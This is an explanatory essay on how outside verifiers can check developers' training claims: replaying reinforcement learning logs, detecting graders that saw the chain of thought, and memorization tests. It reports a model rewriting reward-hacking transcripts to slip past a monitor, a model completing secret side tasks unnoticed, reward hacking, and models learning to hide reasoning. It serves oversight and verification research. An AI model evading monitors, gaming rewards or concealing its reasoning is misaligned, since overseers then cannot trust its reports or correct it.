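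The evaluation group METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples of its checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and records of misbehaviour that monitors flagged. Transluce, which studies AI evaluations, will get OpenAI's alignment tests and their results. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity. Each group is answering a different question, so comparing their results will not show which kind of access was most useful.

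Apollo's claim about incentives covers every reward in every training run, so it matters who decides which checkpoints and data count as "selected" and "relevant". If OpenAI decides, Apollo could find a bad incentive in that material but could not rule one out elsewhere. The claim would be much better supported if Apollo drew its own random sample from a sealed list of all the training environments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, although Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

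### Records of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, most of the data consists of the model's own attempts at tasks, called episodes, trajectories or rollouts. A program called a grader scores each attempt. The attempts at step 500 depend on the model's weights at that step, which depend on all the training before it.

The developer can't use Choi and colleagues' method of deriving a seed from the data before training, but it can still commit in advance to the starting weights, the tasks, the grader's code and weights, the settings, and the random numbers used to choose tasks and sample the model's outputs. If every calculation were exactly reproducible, these commitments would determine the whole run, so the developer couldn't choose the outputs, even though nobody would know them beforehand.

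A verifier could then check a step at three points:

1. It restores the checkpoint and has the model attempt the same tasks again with the recorded random numbers. Matching outputs show that this model wrote them.
2. It runs the committed grader on the outputs. Matching scores show that the rewards came from the declared grader.
3. It recomputes the update from the outputs and scores, as in ordinary replay.

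If any of these checks is left out, a dishonest developer could exploit the gap. Suppose the hypothetical chat model's developer had a second model, trained on the pathogen texts, write some of the answers, and logged them as the chat model's own. Recomputing the updates would not reveal the substitution, because the updates were computed from the logged answers. Having the chat model generate its answers again would reveal it if the verifier picked an affected step.

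The first check takes the most computation and is the most fragile. Small rounding differences can change a single word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Large systems often generate answers on separate machines using slightly older weights, so the log has to identify which weights produced each answer. When the model works with websites or other outside services, the verifier can't make them respond as they did originally, so it has to use the logged responses, which the developer could have invented.

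An intact log that replays correctly may still be the log of the wrong run. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, makes this point with small networks trained on two simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Liu linked the log entries with fingerprints and replayed the recorded actions in the simulator to check that they produced the recorded results. This method verifies the record of what happened in the simulator, but Liu notes that it does not recover the changing weights or the gradients and cannot establish that whoever kept the record was honest.

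A developer could carry out two training runs, one with clean tasks and one with tasks that reward deception, then hand over the log of the clean run with the model from the other. Every recorded action would still replay. To connect the log to the model, the developer must record a fingerprint of the weights that produced each entry, the final fingerprint must match the released file, and the verifier must regenerate some of the outputs from the fingerprinted weights.

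Even an accurate training log may not be enough to predict how a model will behave. Liu trained eight networks on each task, changing only the random seed, and summarised each network's behaviour as a set of rules. The rule sets overlapped substantially, but in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance. The networks were tiny, so the figure has little bearing on language models. But for a model of any size, knowing how it was trained is different from knowing what it learned.

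The log of a large training run contains far more episodes than people can examine, so Anthropic uses automated monitoring to review them. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of this monitoring. The researchers gave a key component examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. The component detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe problems.

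The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them look innocent. A single attempt never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, it brought about 40% of the hacks below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. But a dishonest developer with a copy of the inspector's monitor could use the same method to alter a log before an inspection. The inspector could respond by regenerating a sample of the episodes, since the model would be unlikely to reproduce the rewritten versions.

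In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also recommend keeping transcripts of AI agents in storage that nobody can overwrite. Like a published fingerprint, such storage prevents later editing but cannot ensure that the original entry was true.

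### Graders and the chain of thought

The Indian Express reports that, under the same guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. This text is useful for safety because a model that plans to cheat may say so there. If a grader gives lower scores for such admissions, the model may learn to leave them out and still cheat.

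"Our graders never saw the chain of thought" is a claim about procedure and, like an exclusion claim, it has to be true of every environment in the run. Two leading developers have found that it was false of their own training.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, the reasoning reached preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

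The company had exposed a model's reasoning to graders before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

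Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, contrasted this with OpenAI, which it praised for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. It based this partly on how willing OpenAI's models were to describe their intention to misbehave. OpenAI then found the same kind of fault in its own runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when graders have access to the chain of thought, and used it to scan past training runs. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, such graders had scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

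The company's own records showed that well-informed outsiders had judged the training too favourably from the models' behaviour. An outside verifier with only the weights would have been even less likely to notice the problem, since a fault in 1.5% of trajectories may not visibly change behaviour.

Finding the larger Anthropic error in the records should have been easy. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of them contained the chain of thought, the chance of seeing at least one would be

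$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For a fault in 0.01% of samples, the chance of finding it would be about 1%, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000 samples. These faults usually occur in particular environments, though, so random sampling is probably not the best approach. If a bug affects every episode in an environment, inspecting one grader input from each environment would find it, however rare that environment is. The verifier would need a complete list of environments.

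Redwood Research also proposes an active test. The verifier takes a recorded trajectory, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader must have had access to the reasoning. If scores typically vary by one point on a ten-point scale, comparing 100 original and 100 altered trajectories gives a standard error of about 0.14 points, too large to detect an average shift of 0.1 points. With 10,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.014 points, and the shift is easy to detect.

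This test needs the actual graders, so it is possible only in cooperative verification. A developer could hand over different graders from the ones it used. Commitments to the graders' code and weights, combined with a check that the graders reproduce the recorded scores, would make this substitution difficult.

### The effects of exposure

A verifier who knows that an exposure occurred still does not know how much harm it did. OpenAI argued that the harm was small. Graders that saw the chain of thought gave rewards similar to those from graders that did not, and a score for how easily monitors could interpret the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The company also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the exposure had not changed this score.

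Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern raised by the exposure. The remaining concern is about effects too small or specific for these measurements to detect. Graders that could not see the reasoning also disagreed with one another when their prompts differed slightly. If they disagreed 3% of the time, for example, the measurements would miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning.

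The reviewer imagines a model that mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a lower reward only when it does. With 1.5% of trajectories affected, this would happen in 15 of every million trajectories (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The model might stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the overall score would barely change. The reviewer estimates that there is perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed something like this.

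Whether so few trajectories could have such an effect depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI keeps secret. The reviewer guesses it might have involved ten trillion tokens. By that estimate, the exposure would have influenced about 1.5 billion tokens if it changed rewards in 1% of the affected trajectories. In experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded the reasoning and saw no substantial changes in the properties it measured. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. The reviewer answers that a rare admission of bad intentions might disappear faster than those properties change.

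According to the review, the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only what helped its case. A verifier dealing with a possibly dishonest developer is in the same position. It would need the grader inputs, the rewards and the size of the run, and would have to repeat the comparisons itself.

Even if a developer truthfully says that no grader saw a model's reasoning, the model could have learned to write tidy reasoning from older models' text, which developers often use to train new models. Anthropic explains that Mythos Preview trained early on transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves trained on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts had also passed through filters that could read the chain of thought.

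In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what appears in its chain of thought. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improved its ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. They acknowledge that these abilities are only rough indicators of how well monitoring works, but the findings give a forensic examiner several innocent explanations for reasoning that reveals little.

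Anthropic tested whether models could carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The grader error may have contributed to the increase, and so may greater general ability. Anthropic has full access to the training records and says it does not know how much the error affected the model's reasoning, so a verifier with only the weights could hardly infer the cause from the 3.8% rate.

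A developer can respond by testing the property the procedure was meant to protect. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates how well its models can be monitored, during training and before deployment. Such tests can reveal damage from any source, including inherited data. But a model that has learned to hide one rare kind of thought may pass them, so the record of what the graders saw is still worth checking.

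### The place of memorization tests

Memorization tests help most when records exist but are incomplete or would take too much compute to replay in full, because the tests can cover every training segment for which the developer kept the data and a checkpoint. If one checkpoint is missing, the verifier can compare the checkpoints before and after it, but learns less about the order of the data between them.

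A verifier with a copy of the pathogen corpus could refute the exclusion claim by showing that the corpus's memorization score jumped during training while the scores of similar, unused texts did not, even if the corpus appears nowhere in the developer's record. Finding no jump would be reassuring only if the verifier had shown that the test could detect the same amount of comparable text at the same point in training, for instance by adding known papers to a rerun of that segment.

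The tests miss any text that the verifier does not think to measure, and they are poor at detecting training on paraphrases. If another model rewrote the pathogen papers, the chat model could learn their content while its loss on the original wording fell only slightly.

Reinforcement learning needs a different test altogether. For a plain gradient step on a single output $y$, the change in its log-probability is approximately

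$$\Delta \log \pi(y) \approx \eta A \,\lVert \nabla \log \pi(y) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the output, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A$ is the advantage, meaning how far the reward exceeded the expected reward. If the advantages average zero, the average change over all outputs may also be close to zero, so a test for an overall drop in loss could miss training that really happened. A verifier would have to check whether the changes follow the recorded advantages. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large model, and updates from other outputs would add a lot of noise.

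Such a test could support the claim that the developer trained on certain outputs with certain rewards, but it could not show why an output got its reward. A grader that reads the chain of thought and one that ignores it might give the same score to nearly every answer, and the resulting memorization would look the same.

### The chat model, claim by claim

The hypothetical developer claimed that it trained its chat model on dataset D, left out a corpus of pathogen texts, and did safety fine-tuning last.

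The claim about D is the easiest to support with records. If the developer committed to the data before training, used a seed derived from it, and sealed its checkpoints, a verifier can replay random segments and apply memorization tests to the others. Passing these checks would be strong evidence that the developer used most of D, but not that it used nothing else.

If a supplier hands over the model without records, the verifier has fewer options, but some are good. If the original developer published its weights, a test of descent can show that the supplier's model derives from them. The evidence that the original model was trained on D then applies to the supplier's model too, because later training doesn't remove D from its history. Without that link, the verifier could look for canaries or extract long passages. This might establish that the training data included parts of D, but would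 give little evidence of how much of D it included.

To check the claim about the pathogen corpus, a verifier needs a record of training from the random starting weights to the released model, with no unexplained base model along the way. A record of the fine-tuning alone would leave the claim almost untested. The verifier also has to search the training data itself, and find out which models wrote any synthetic text in it and whether those models had trained on the corpus. Together, this evidence could support the claim well for this model.

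An honest developer may be wrong about this claim because filters make mistakes, so saying that it "filtered out" the corpus is a weaker claim than saying that none of it remained. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the training computation but removed many harmless documents. It is less clear how thorough a filter must be, particularly for larger models that learn more from each text. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

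For a safety decision, the model's knowledge may matter more than the claim about its training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred information that was only implicit in their training data. A model trained entirely on permitted biology could therefore contain some of the information in the excluded papers. The verifier should test for dangerous knowledge directly, and use the training record as evidence of whether such knowledge is hidden in the model or could easily be recovered.

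A verifier that has only the supplier's weights file can refute the claim that the model was not trained on pathogen papers, but cannot confirm it. Extracting a long passage from such a paper would be nearly decisive evidence that the weights in the file were trained on it, although the supplier might have done that training after the developer released the model. If the tests find nothing, the verifier should remain about as doubtful as before, or become more doubtful if the supplier had a reason to hide something.

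A verifier can test the claim that safety fine-tuning came last by replaying the record of the final stage from the last pretraining checkpoint. The replay can show that the fine-tuning happened and that it produced the sealed final weights. If the developer used reinforcement learning for this stage, the verifier should also regenerate some of the model's answers, rerun the graders on them, and inspect what the graders received.

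The other part of the claim, that no further training followed, holds if the file's fingerprint matches the published one. A mismatch proves only that the file changed, which could happen just from converting the weights to a smaller number format. The verifier could apply common conversions to the developer's published weights and check whether any produces the supplier's file. If none does, and the file still descends from the chat model, the safest assumption is that someone trained it further and that the developer's safety claims no longer apply.
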